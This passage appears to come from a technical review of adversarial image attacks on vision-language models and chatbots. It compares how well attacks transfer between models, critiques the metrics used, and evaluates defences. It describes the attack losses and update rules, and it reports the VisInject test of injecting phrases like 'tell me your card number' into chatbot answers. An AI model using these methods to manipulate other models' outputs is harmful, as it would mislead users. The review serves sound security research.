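The larger DarkLLM averages 63.3% working from a caption, while AnyAttack, which receives the target photo itself, averages 53.0%. When another model rewrote the captions in more detail, DarkLLM's success rates on the five commercial models were still between 57% and 68%.

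Part of the lead may come from better surrogates. In the same table, M-Attack averages 33% with one of DarkLLM's two surrogates, 52% with the other and 79% with both. AnyAttack used a smaller version of CLIP and two ImageNet networks.

Answers that pass this test often resemble the target only loosely. On GPT-4o, 67.7% of the answers passed the threshold, but the average similarity over all answers was 0.28. The passing answers therefore averaged at most about 0.41, even if every failed answer scored zero. The judge's instructions describe ratings between 0.3 and 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", meaning that the general theme is the same but the descriptions differ. If the target is a pair of stuffed bears on a bench, a caption about children's toys might pass.

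Zhang and colleagues recommend AnyAttack's cosine loss for captioning and used it on the commercial chatbots. In this test, the MSCOCO version with this loss succeeded on only 4% to 8% of images, while the Flickr30K version reached 20% to 34%. The two datasets are similar, so such a large gap in results suggests a problem with the published weights or with how Sun and colleagues ran them.

Sun and colleagues also report that one perturbation can disrupt segmentation models, CLIP and chatbots at the same time. But the chatbot success rates they list for this perturbation exactly match those of the separate targeted attack on all four models shown. These figures probably come from the targeted generator, so they aren't evidence for the combined attack.

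### Disturbed answers and delivered content

A perturbation can change a chatbot's answer without putting the attacker's content into it. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) used AnyAttack's public weights to measure the two effects separately.

The researchers began with seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". For each phrase, they optimised an abstract-looking image to make open chatbots output it whatever the user asks. They passed this image through AnyAttack's encoder and decoder and added the resulting noise, again limited to 16/255, to seven ordinary pictures. Four open models then answered 15 harmless questions about the clean and altered pictures, producing 6,615 pairs of answers.

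A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged each pair of answers twice, once for how much the altered picture's answer differed from the clean picture's answer, and once for whether it contained anything related to the target phrase that the clean picture's answer lacked.

| Outcome | Share of the 6,615 pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording changed, by an automatic text comparison | 66.4% |
| Answer changed substantially or completely, by the judge | 46.6% |
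| Any content related to the target | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| A close variant or the phrase itself | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The phrase itself, word for word or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

According to the same judge, outputs were substantially disturbed about 60 times as often as they showed even a faint trace of the target. A study that counts changed answers as successes can therefore report a high success rate for an attack that almost never produces the target content. To claim targeted success, a study has to test for the chosen content and report how strict that test is alongside the success rate.

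The judge probably missed some cases. Compared with labels from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, it missed two of three close variants and two of six fainter traces, but had no false positives. Even if the true delivery rate were three times the measured rate, it would be only slightly above 2%.

The two near-verbatim cases are uncertain. Both involve the web address, which appeared when a model transcribed a screenshot of program code. The address is a standard placeholder in technical writing, so a model confused by noise might produce it without steering. Pictures with random noise of the same strength would have been a useful control for both these cases and the disturbance rates.

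Liu and Lao report that the traces of target content cluster on screenshots and documents. Their counts don't support this on the broadest measure, where the four screenshots and documents averaged 7.25 cases each (29 in total) and the three photographs averaged 7 (21 in total).

One of the four models, BLIP-2, accounts for a third of the pairs and showed no change. Liu and Lao suggest that its design may filter out the noise, because it compresses each image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. A simpler explanation is that BLIP-2 sometimes just repeated the question, as they mention in their appendix, which would produce the same answer for any image. BLIP-2 also doesn't appear to be immune, since the noise did pull its captions toward the target in AnyAttack's own captioning test. Among the other three models' pairs, the judge found substantial disturbance in 70% and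 some target content in 1.1%, so the gap remains as wide.

VisInject is an indirect test of AnyAttack. Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder to reproduce the content of natural photographs, but Liu and Lao gave it an abstract image with a sentence hidden in it. The encoder reduces that image to a short vector, which may preserve a theme such as payment but lose the exact words. In one case, the target was "card number", but the model described an "account number" that was absent from its answer for the clean image. The results are therefore strong evidence against using AnyAttack to plant a specific sentence, but much weaker evidence against using it to make a model describe a different scene.

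## Model transfer compared with directly optimised perturbations

C-PGC, AnyAttack and DarkLLM all train a generator, and all three have some success on models the attacker never had. But an attacker can also do without the extra network and adjust the perturbation's pixel values directly. For a universal perturbation $\delta$ with budget $\epsilon$, each step is

$$\delta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L})\big)$$

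where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, averaged over a batch of images. The loss, surrogate and images can be the same as for a generator. If generators improve transfer, they should beat this procedure when everything else is equal. Published comparisons rarely keep everything else equal.

### Three universal attacks without a generator

ETU (2024) optimises one image perturbation against a single surrogate model. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ETU's loss as using the relation between images and captions and balancing the effect of the whole perturbation against that of its parts. ETU also mixes each training image with itself and with others, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on particular images.

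X-Transfer, which Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, introduced, has a simpler loss and many more surrogates. The loss is the cosine similarity between an encoder's embeddings of the altered and the clean image, so training needs no captions. The surrogates come from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 publicly available CLIP encoders. Computing gradients through the whole pool at every step would be slow, so the program picks a few encoders each time, using a rule designed for gamblers who face slot machines with unknown payouts. The encoders with the highest scores go next:

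$$\text{score}_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of encoder $i$'s loss, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has picked that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of picks. A high $R_i$ means that the encoder's outputs for the altered images are still similar to those for the originals, so the perturbation is still weak against that encoder. The second term favours encoders that the program has rarely picked. Suppose that after 1,000 picks, encoder A has been picked 100 times, with an average similarity of 0.2, and encoder B 40 times, with an average of 0.1. Their scores are 0.57 and 0.69, so the program picks B next, even though the perturbation already works better against B.

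X-Transfer makes one pass over ImageNet in batches of 1,024, which is about 1,250 steps. With a pool of 16 encoders, this takes 0.3 GPU-days if each step uses one encoder and 8.0 if each step uses all 16.

The Hierarchical Refinement Attack, or HRA, comes from Zhang and colleagues, the same three researchers who made ETU. It returns to a single surrogate and concentrates on the direction of each step:

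$$\tilde g=g+0.9\,g_{\text{previous}}+0.1\,g_{\text{future}}$$

Here $g$ is the current gradient. To estimate the future gradient, the program takes a few trial steps ahead, calculates the gradient at each and averages the results. This is meant to avoid a solution that works only on the surrogate. Two trial steps increase the training time from 229 to 553 seconds on one graphics card, which is still very short. The paper's formula adds the future gradient, but its pseudocode subtracts it, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

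HRA also changes one word per caption. It masks each word in the training captions to find the most influential words, inserts these candidates into other captions, and keeps those that move the embeddings most. Because the candidates are already words, HRA does not need to convert a vector into a word, as C-PGC does.

### DarkLLM's comparison of untargeted attacks

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that includes both kinds of attack. They tested universal perturbations with a limit of 12/255 on four of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP encoders: ResNet101, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. They also attacked the captions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 chat model. Attack success rate here means the share of the clean score that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.

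| Attack and surrogate | Generator | Number of surrogates | Zero-shot classification, seven datasets | Retrieval (captions / images) | Captioning, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC, ResNet101 | Yes | 1 | 37.7% | 33.2% / 26.3% | 1.5% |
| C-PGC, ViT-B/16 | Yes | 1 | 64.0% | 51.6% / 52.7% | 11.5% |
| ETU, ViT-B/16 | No | 1 | 63.9% | 49.0% / 46.5% | 17.8% |
| X-Transfer, basic version | No | 1 | 53.0% | 33.7% / 30.4% | 9.6% |
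| X-Transfer, pool | No | 16 | 76.5% | 59.7% / 55.2% | 21.0% |
| DarkLLM, pool | Yes | 16 | 76.5% | 62.9% / 59.3% | 19.3% |

Using a generator makes no visible difference to classification results. C-PGC and ETU perform about equally well with one surrogate model each, as do DarkLLM and X-Transfer with 16 each. The second pair is closest to a controlled test, because DarkLLM's untargeted generator minimises the same similarity loss as X-Transfer and uses a surrogate pool based on X-Transfer's. In retrieval, DarkLLM is three to four points ahead, but its untargeted generator was also trained for eight passes over ImageNet, compared with one for X-Transfer.

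The single-surrogate attacks have an unfair advantage in this table. C-PGC and ETU were trained on OpenAI's ViT-B/16, and a second version of C-PGC was trained on ResNet101. Both encoders are among the four victims, while the surrogate pools of X-Transfer and DarkLLM include none of the four. If C-PGC's ViT-B/16 version removed the whole clean score on its own surrogate, its average on the other three encoders would be 52%. The benefit of using 16 surrogates instead of one is therefore between 12 and 25 points. For the ResNet101 version, the average on the other three could be as low as 17%.

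This could also explain why the basic version of X-Transfer, which didn't train on any of the victims, seems so much weaker than C-PGC and ETU. (Huang and colleagues describe it as using one surrogate, while Sun and colleagues' notes mention several.) The three are nearly level in Huang and colleagues' own tests, which cover eight classification datasets and nine victims (five of OpenAI's 2021 encoders and four encoders from 2023 and 2024). The best version of C-PGC averages 51.6%, ETU 49.8% and the basic version of X-Transfer 48.4%. Meta-UAP, an attack optimised on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers without using CLIP, averages 50.8%. AdvCLIP's patches average about 3%, which is unsurprising for an attack designed for a single known encoder.

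Both papers probably tested C-PGC without its word change, because neither mentions the replaced word and both define the attacked score by the altered images alone. Omitting the word change makes the comparison of image perturbations fairer, but it also removes the main source of C-PGC's lead in its own tests. In those tests, C-PGC's image perturbation alone had a small lead over ETU's, which is the best evidence that C-PGC's generator or its loss helps at all with transfer.

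### The surrogate pool and the loss

The average success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack in classification rises from 48.4% with one surrogate to 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. Most of the gain comes by the pool of 16. The later gains may not come from pool size alone, because the larger pools also used more encoders at each step (4, 8 and 16 respectively).

Having a pool of encoders matters much more than how they are chosen from it. With the pool of 16, random choice reaches 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the slot-machine rule. Random choice therefore delivers 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained over a single surrogate. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the random result significantly poorer and describe the reward used to rank encoders as the primary driver of the attack's success.

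ETU's loss and the simpler one are about equally good with one surrogate, but only the simpler one benefits from a pool. When Huang and colleagues combined the pool of 16 with ETU's loss, the success rate was 48.2%, slightly below ETU's 49.8% with its usual single surrogate. They conclude that a generic loss is essential for using many surrogates, but they don't investigate why ETU's loss doesn't benefit. Its caption and region terms may suit one encoder's embedding space but conflict across sixteen. A pool can also help a generator. In Sun and colleagues' ablation, DarkLLM transferred better with a pool than with any single surrogate they tried.

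X-Transfer can also produce patches, and perturbations with a limit on Euclidean length. Both seem to improve even more with larger pools, but these results aren't good evidence that the larger pool is the cause. The patch's average success rate is 49.9% with 16 encoders, 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64. However, training penalises the patch's area instead of fixing it, and Huang and colleagues set this penalty three times as high for the smallest pool as for the largest, so the attack with 64 encoders could use a larger patch. The Euclidean version has a similar problem, so only the tests with a limit of 12/255 per pixel hold the budget constant.

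The surrogate data matter less than the surrogate models. With the pool of 16 models, replacing ImageNet with the much smaller MSCOCO lowers the average success rate from 69.2% to 65.4%.

### How a changed word affects the comparison

HRA's ablation measures the image and word changes separately, which C-PGC's experiments only partly do. The surrogate is CLIP's ViT-B/16, and the victims are four other CLIP encoders (2021), ALBEF (2021) and TCL (2022). The table gives the share of correct R@1 matches on Flickr30K that become wrong, averaged over both retrieval directions.

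| Attack | Four CLIP encoders | ALBEF and TCL | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETU (image only) | 41.3% | 17.6% | 33.4% |
| HRA, image only | 57.6% | 22.6% | 45.9% |
| HRA, word only | 53.9% | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| C-PGC, image and word | 59.6% | 41.1% | 53.4% |
| HRA, image and word | 76.6% | 60.1% | 71.1% |

Replacing one word does almost as much damage as C-PGC's whole attack, and on ALBEF and TCL it does more. Comparing an image-only attack with one that also changes captions is therefore weak evidence of how well their image perturbations transfer. Much of the effect of HRA's word could still come from removing the word it replaces. Putting the same word in a random position, with the image perturbation unchanged, lowers the success rate from 71.1% to 63.0%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a random word in the best position.

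HRA's image perturbation clearly outperforms ETU's, even though both use a single surrogate and no generator. The update rule probably accounts for part of the difference. With the word change included, the success rate is 60.9% without HRA's special gradient rule, 68.0% with ordinary momentum and 71.1% with the full rule. The result for ordinary momentum is doubtful because its reported success rate for text retrieval on the surrogate itself is 35.7%, slightly lower than with the word change alone.

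Ren and colleagues found the same problem in attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image. Since SGA (2023), many of these attacks have used three stages. They change a word in the caption, alter the image to move it away from the new caption, then return to the clean caption and replace a word to suit the altered image. Ren and colleagues compared such attacks with much simpler ones, with changes limited to 2/255 per pixel and one replaced word. The figures here are success rates at R@1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

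| Attack | CLIP, transformer (captions / images) | TCL (captions / images) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (image only) | 8.3% / 13.1% | 3.7% / 8.1% |
| BERT-Attack (word only) | 29.2% / 43.2% | 12.8% / 28.1% |
| SGA (three stages) | 32.4% / 44.1% | 45.8% / 55.4% |
| SimVLA | 52.5% / 60.2% | 63.7% / 72.9% |

On CLIP, changing one word alone achieves nearly all of SGA's success. On TCL, which closely resembles the surrogate, the image perturbation makes a large difference. Averaging results over the two victim models would hide this contrast.

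Removing SGA's third stage improves its transfer to CLIP, from 32.4% to 35.7% for captions and from 44.1% to 48.3% for images. The third stage pushes images and captions further apart on the surrogate, so a change that increases damage to the surrogate can reduce damage to other models.

SimVLA, Ren and colleagues' own attack, omits that stage. It chooses the word to replace by comparing masked captions with the image instead of with the original caption, and it ignores the least relevant word when altering the image. SimVLA also uses a newer optimiser, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of its simpler design. Much of its advantage on CLIP seems to depend on the small pixel budget. For caption retrieval, its lead over the strongest competing attack falls from 14.7 points at 2/255 to 8.1 at 8/255 and 0.9 at 16/255.

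Ren and colleagues compared no universal or generator-based attacks, so their results can't be used to rank C-PGC or HRA. The results do show which baselines papers on such attacks should include: the word change alone, the image change alone, and the attack with each stage removed.

### Explanations of model transfer

Researchers have proposed that perturbations transfer because models share a training objective, because they have similar architectures, or because a diverse set of surrogates prevents the attack from exploiting features specific to one model.

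Zhang and colleagues support the first explanation by observing that perturbations made on CLIP's ViT-B/16 work better on CLIP's ResNet50 than on ALBEF or TCL. But ResNet50 might be easier to fool. Comparing different surrogates on the same victim is a better test, and their results allow it. The table makes this comparison for ETU, which does not alter captions. The figures are again R@1 success rates averaged over both retrieval directions, and the dashes mark white-box tests.

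| Surrogate | ResNet50 (CLIP) | ResNet101 (CLIP) | ViT-B/16 (CLIP) | ViT-L/14 (CLIP) | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (CLIP) | 59.1% | 53.4% | – | 24.7% | 15.2% |
| ResNet50 (CLIP) | – | 41.0% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| ALBEF | 30.8% | 22.7% | 13.9% | 17.3% | – |
| TCL | 33.6% | 23.9% | 13.6% | 16.6% | 24.3% |

CLIP's ViT-B/16, ALBEF and TCL use the same image architecture, but a perturbation made on CLIP's ViT-B/16 is almost twice as successful against CLIP's ResNet50 as one made on ALBEF or TCL. Training must therefore matter, although the table can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because OpenAI trained its CLIP encoders on the same image-caption pairs. Zhang and colleagues also had to shrink the ALBEF and TCL perturbations to fit CLIP's smaller images, which may have weakened them.

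Sun and colleagues found that X-Transfer's perturbation removes 76.5% of the clean classification score on the four CLIP encoders but only 2% to 5% of the score of SAM 2, a segmentation model from 2024. SAM 2 differs from CLIP in its training objective, data and architecture, so this is also evidence that transfer requires some shared basis, but it does not show which one.

Similar architecture only partly explains transfer. A perturbation made on the transformer ViT-B/16 works better against ResNet101 than one made on ResNet50, even though ResNet50 is closest to ResNet101 in architecture. Transfer is also asymmetric, at 59.1% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet50 and 13.4% in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models capture the features that others learn, but not the reverse. Huang and colleagues likewise found that convolutional surrogates do poorly against transformers, while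 transformer surrogates also work against convolutional models. The choice of surrogate can therefore matter more than the choice of attack. In Sun and colleagues' test, C-PGC falls from 64.0% to 37.7% when ResNet101 replaces ViT-B/16 as the surrogate.

The main evidence that surrogate diversity helps is that X-Transfer improves with larger pools of encoders. The encoders it picks most often are mostly large transformers, which are hard to fool, and they come from several training datasets. But Huang and colleagues didn't compare a varied pool with an equally large pool of similar encoders, so the improvement could come from the number of encoders rather than their diversity.

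Untargeted perturbations usually look like meaningless texture, but many of X-Transfer's resemble buildings with scattered, letter-like marks. Perturbations optimised on encoders trained on satellite images look like satellite images, whereas changing the images used in the optimisation has little effect on the pattern. This fits the idea that the perturbation contains features the surrogate encoders learned in training, and that other encoders respond to it because they learned similar features.

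### Transfer to chat models

Many chat models contain a CLIP encoder or a closely related one. Huang and colleagues tested four such models from 2023 whose image encoders were not in X-Transfer's pools. The table shows the share of the clean score that each attack removes, first for captioning on MSCOCO and then for question answering on OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge.

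| Victim model | C-PGC | ETU | X-Transfer, basic | X-Transfer, pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 19.9% / 13.4% | 22.9% / 13.3% | 34.1% / 20.5% | 53.3% / 28.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.5% / 9.7% | 17.2% / 11.7% | 9.4% / 17.8% | 29.6% / 31.5% |
| MiniGPT4-v2 | 12.1% / 6.0% | 11.9% / 6.3% | 12.3% / 6.2% | 28.6% / 17.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 13.0% / 17.2% | 8.5% / 15.1% | 18.9% / 22.7% | 64.1% / 53.7% |

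The pool again makes the largest difference, raising the average from 18% to 38%, compared with 12% for C-PGC and 13% for ETU. The damage also depends on parts of the model other than the image encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same image encoder, but OpenFlamingo's captions suffer far more, and the same is true of BLIP-2 compared with MiniGPT4-v2. A larger pool doesn't always help. On MiniGPT4-v2 with VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, the pool of 64 removes only 4.0% of the score, while an older attack on image classifiers removes 8.7%.

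Direct optimisation can also produce targeted universal perturbations. Huang and colleagues optimised perturbations for ten chosen texts and added each text to the list of classes in zero-shot classification. With the pool of 64, the nine victim encoders matched an average of 80.4% of images to the attacker's text. Control over chat models was weaker: the highest average BLEU-4 score, which measures shared word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, was 17.8, although Huang and colleagues write that the answers closely match the target text.

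### LAMP and questions about several images

The attacks so far assume that the model receives one image at a time. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who places altered advertisements or comments on a web page, where a chat model processes them alongside images the attacker doesn't control. LAMP directly optimises two universal perturbations, each limited to 12/255 per pixel, and adds them to two of the images in a question. Its surrogate is the frozen 2024 chat model Mantis-CLIP. Training uses 17,000 multi-image examples and takes about 48 GPU-hours.

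The loss has five terms. One makes the correct answer less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{lm}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1-P_i)$$

$P_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token at position $i$. If this falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the token's contribution falls from about 2.3 to 0.1. Two more terms push the language model's internal vectors and attention weights away from their values for clean images. A "contagious" term increases the attention that clean images and text pay to the altered images, so that the disturbance spreads:

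$$\mathcal{L}_{ctg}=-\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\;\sum_{i\in\text{clean}}\;\sum_{j\in\text{altered}}A^{(l)}_{h,i,j}$$

Here $A^{(l)}_{h,i,j}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and the model has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each. The last term weakens the link between an image and its label in the text, such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on the order of the images.

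Ishmam and colleagues trained LAMP and the baselines on Mantis-CLIP and tested them on five sets of questions about several images. Attack success rate here is the share of wrong answers, averaged over the five sets.

| Victim model | C-PGC | ETU | LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-CLIP (2024, the surrogate) | 44.2% | 48.9% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-SigLIP (2024) | 44.8% | 48.7% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-Idefics2 (2024) | 43.2% | 46.5% | 72.4% |
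| VILA-1.5 (2024) | 53.1% | 55.3% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (2024) | 57.7% | 58.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) | 61.5% | 64.4% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (2025) | 60.6% | 62.5% | 79.4% |

All three attacks appear to work better on the Qwen models than on the surrogate they trained on, the opposite of what usually happens. This is probably because the measure includes questions the victim would get wrong even without an attack. The paper doesn't report error rates on clean images. The gaps between attacks are more informative. LAMP leads ETU by 15 to 26 points on every model, and ETU leads C-PGC by one to five points. The ETU figure for Mantis-CLIP calls for some caution, because another baseline has exactly the same results on all five sets. LAMP also does some of its damage by confusing the model. On NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two pictures is true, Mantis-CLIP gets 52.7% wrong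 under attack, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

LAMP's lead is weak evidence about generators, because its loss works inside the language model and targets questions with several images, which the baselines were not designed for. With only the first loss term, LAMP averages 53.9% on Mantis-CLIP, about five points above ETU. The other four terms add 18 points.

A separate comparison with X-Transfer is unreliable because its success rates may not all measure the same thing. On LLaVA, Ishmam and colleagues list success rates of 73.1% for captioning and 74.5% for question answering, compared with 29.6% and 31.5% for X-Transfer. The X-Transfer figures match those published by Huang and colleagues, which are percentage drops from the model's score on clean images. Ishmam and colleagues define their own measure in two ways, once as Huang and colleagues do and once as the similarity between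 the model's answer and the word "Unknown".

Direct optimisation transferred better to the newest chat models in these comparisons, which date from 2025 and appear in DarkLLM's targeted tests. With the same two CLIP surrogates, M-Attack beat the larger DarkLLM by 22 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, 8 on Gemini 3 Flash and 4 on GPT-5-mini, but M-Attack has to optimise a new perturbation for every image.

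## Defences and how well they hold

A defender can clean the image or caption before the model receives it, change the model, or try to detect and reject altered inputs. Most published tests of these defences are weak because the researchers made the perturbation for an undefended model and only then switched on the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and includes it in training, for example by passing every altered image through the same cleaning step before computing the loss. A defence that works only against an unaware attacker may fail once its design becomes public.

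The tests also cover different kinds of model. Tests of defences against AdvCLIP and X-Transfer use CLIP, and those against C-PGC use CLIP and four related models, including ALBEF. Gen-AF and ZePAD, the two most elaborate defences, come from work on image-only encoders.

### Cleaning the input

Zhou and colleagues tried to disrupt AdvCLIP's patch by adding Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the images. They report, with results shown only in charts, that the noise considerably reduced the model's ordinary retrieval accuracy but only slightly affected the attack. The attack's resilience is unsurprising, because the patch's pixels can take any value and moderate noise leaves a strong pattern largely intact. The patch was also made without knowledge of this defence, so an attacker who adapted to it could do at least as well.

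C-PGC's faint pattern should be easier to remove. Fang and colleagues tested three kinds of smoothing, which blend each pixel with its neighbours, and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. They also tested two cleaning methods based on neural networks. NRP is a network trained to remove adversarial patterns, while DiffPure adds noise to the image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. For the caption, they used LanguageTool, which corrects spelling and grammar.

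The table gives C-PGC's attack success rate for text retrieval on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate. As before, this rate is the share of correct R@1 matches that become wrong.

| Cleaning method | ALBEF | TCL | X-VLM | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13% | 62.11% | 20.53% | 43.10% | 54.40% | 44.79% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 37.92% | 32.40% | 19.31% | 42.49% | 50.00% | 29.65% |
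| Median smoothing | 53.13% | 39.54% | 20.43% | 46.31% | 57.90% | 33.75% |
| Average smoothing | 29.09% | 29.61% | 17.89% | 42.98% | 49.74% | 27.55% |
| JPEG | 59.30% | 42.34% | 21.65% | 41.26% | 53.50% | 37.01% |
| NRP | 32.33% | 20.19% | 14.63% | 48.40% | 59.72% | 30.28% |
| NRP and LanguageTool | 29.05% | 21.33% | 15.55% | 47.19% | 56.82% | 28.23% |
| DiffPure | 64.34% | 65.22% | 66.06% | 78.08% | 82.25% | 70.45% |

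Fang and colleagues consider NRP combined with LanguageTool a decent choice against C-PGC. It lowers the attack's success rate on ALBEF from 90.13% to 29.05%, but average smoothing, which is far simpler, lowers it to 29.09%. The combination has a clearer advantage in image retrieval, where it lowers the rate on ALBEF from 88.82% to 35.23%, compared with 44.91% for average smoothing.

None of these methods protects CLIP much. The largest improvement on either version is less than five points, and NRP makes the results worse. One likely reason is that cleaning the image leaves the replaced word in the caption, and that word causes much of C-PGC's damage on models other than the surrogate. Adding LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, to NRP lowers the attack's success rate only from 44.0% to 42.8%, averaged over both retrieval directions and the five models other than ALBEF. LanguageTool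 has little to correct because C-PGC's learned words, such as "luckily", are correctly spelled and often fit the grammar of the sentence.

DiffPure lowers the attack's success rate only on ALBEF and raises it on the other five models. The increase is small on TCL, from 62.11% to 65.22%, but on X-VLM the rate more than triples, from a fifth to two thirds. Fang and colleagues suggest that DiffPure removes texture or meaning that these models need. Their figures support this, because the attack alone can't explain the increase on X-VLM. Most of the additional errors probably come from DiffPure itself, and running unaltered images through it would have shown how many. The same control would help with the other methods, since smoothing also removes useful detail.

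The attacker in these tests didn't know about the cleaning. C-PGC's training resizes the images and adds random noise, which may make the pattern somewhat harder to remove, but it doesn't include any of the cleaning methods tested.

Image-only encoders have the same problem. In the paper that introduced Gen-AF, Zhou, Li and colleagues applied nineteen kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to images of traffic signs altered by AdvEncoder or PAP, two universal attacks on image encoders. Even at the highest of five strengths, AdvEncoder changed more than 40% of the predicted labels. PAP changed more than 55% under every corruption except Gaussian blur. Fog and snow also lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 50% on average, even at the weakest setting.

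### Pruning and retraining the head

Pruning removes a network's less important parameters, which might stop an attack because the perturbation was made for the unpruned encoder. Zhou and colleagues pruned CLIP's ResNet50 and tested AdvCLIP's patch on two retrieval datasets. They conclude that pruning can't stop the attack without reducing normal accuracy, though again they present the results only in charts.

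Zhou, Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with image-only encoders. The attacks weakened only slightly until pruning had removed at least 60% of the parameters, and by then accuracy on clean images had fallen by nearly 30%. They also tried distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the original. The attacks still changed more than half of the predictions on average, and the new networks were less accurate on clean images.

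Adversarial training is the more common way to strengthen a model. The defender alters images during training and teaches the model to give the correct answer for them. Zhou and colleagues applied this to the victim's head. The table compares the drop in retrieval score with and without the defence, averaged over four datasets and both retrieval directions. The figures are calculated from AdvCLIP's published results for patches trained on NUS-WIDE.

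| CLIP encoder | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| ResNet101 | 30.5 | 33.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 38.8 | 40.6 |

The defence had no consistent effect. The drop became smaller in 15 of the 32 individual comparisons and larger in the other 17.

This is a weak test of adversarial training, because CLIP itself stays frozen and the head receives only the damaged embedding. The defender also trained on images with added noise rather than with a patch that replaces part of the picture. Zhou and colleagues don't report clean scores after adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the defence reduced performance in normal use.

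Zhou, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on image-only encoders with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and altered images. When they trained only the head this way, the AdvEncoder and PAP attacks still changed more than half of the predictions on average, so a better defence has to change the encoder.

### How Gen-AF retrains the encoder

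Adversarial training can destroy the features that made a pre-trained encoder useful. Gen-AF tries to avoid this by training in two stages, the first for robustness and the second for accuracy on clean images.

Before the first stage, the program makes an altered copy of each training image with PGD, a gradient attack that takes many small steps. It then trains the encoder and the new head on these copies, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the head, so the encoder changes more slowly than the head.

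The first-stage loss combines the classification error on altered images with a term that preserves the arrangement of the embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{dat}+20\,\mathcal{L}_{gr}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{gr}=\sum_{i,j}\left[W^c_{ij}\log\frac{W^c_{ij}}{W^a_{ij}}+(1-W^c_{ij})\log\frac{1-W^c_{ij}}{1-W^a_{ij}}\right]$$

Here $W^c_{ij}$ measures how closely clean images $i$ and $j$ are related, and $W^a_{ij}$ does the same for their altered versions. These weights come from nearly the same neighbourhood graph that AdvCLIP uses. AdvCLIP trains its patch to make the clean and altered graphs differ, whereas Gen-AF trains the encoder to make them match.

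In the three-neighbour example from the section on AdvCLIP's training, the clean weights were 0.417, 0.333 and 0.250, and an attack that reversed the neighbours' order changed them to 0.250, 0.333 and 0.417. For these three pairs, $\mathcal{L}_{gr}$ is about 0.13, and it is multiplied by 20, which adds about 2.5 to the total loss. If the encoder restores the original order and weights, the term falls to zero.

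In the second stage, the program measures how much each layer contributes to robustness. It changes the weights $\theta_k$ of one layer at a time, within a limit proportional to their size, and looks for the change that most increases the loss on altered images:

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\theta_k\rVert\le\gamma\lVert\theta_k\rVert}\;\mathcal{L}_{dat}(\theta+\Delta\theta_k)-\mathcal{L}_{dat}(\theta)$$

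A small increase means the layer can change without much loss of robustness. The program selects the 20% of layers with the smallest increases, freezes the rest and trains the selected layers on clean images.

Accuracy depends heavily on the learning rates. In a test with an encoder trained by SimCLR, a contrastive method for unlabelled images, an encoder learning rate of 0.01 gave the classifier 24.5% accuracy on clean images and 22.1% on altered ones after the first stage. A rate of 0.0001 gave 77.8% and 75.9%.

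### Gen-AF's results

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested Gen-AF on ResNet18 encoders trained without captions, covering ten training methods, two pre-training datasets and six downstream datasets. They tested five universal attacks, each limited to a change of 10/255 per pixel. Against AdvEncoder's faint pattern, the defended models classified an average of 78.4% of images correctly when their encoders were pre-trained on CIFAR-10, and 70.7% when they were pre-trained on ImageNet.

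The Gen-AF paper describes the method's accuracy on clean images as broadly similar to that of ordinary training, but individual results vary widely around the average. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, Gen-AF lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 93% to 85%, but raised it from 57% to 81% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training rarely improves clean accuracy this much. The ordinary models may have adapted less fully to the new data, which would make Gen-AF's effect on clean accuracy look better than it is.

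Gen-AF also defends against patches by corrupting each image before passing it to the retrained model. With a SimCLR encoder and traffic-sign images, this combination correctly classified more than 90% of images carrying AdvEncoder's patch. Corruption without retraining weakened the patch but also considerably lowered the model's accuracy. The retrained model seems to tolerate corruption better, which makes this step more practical.

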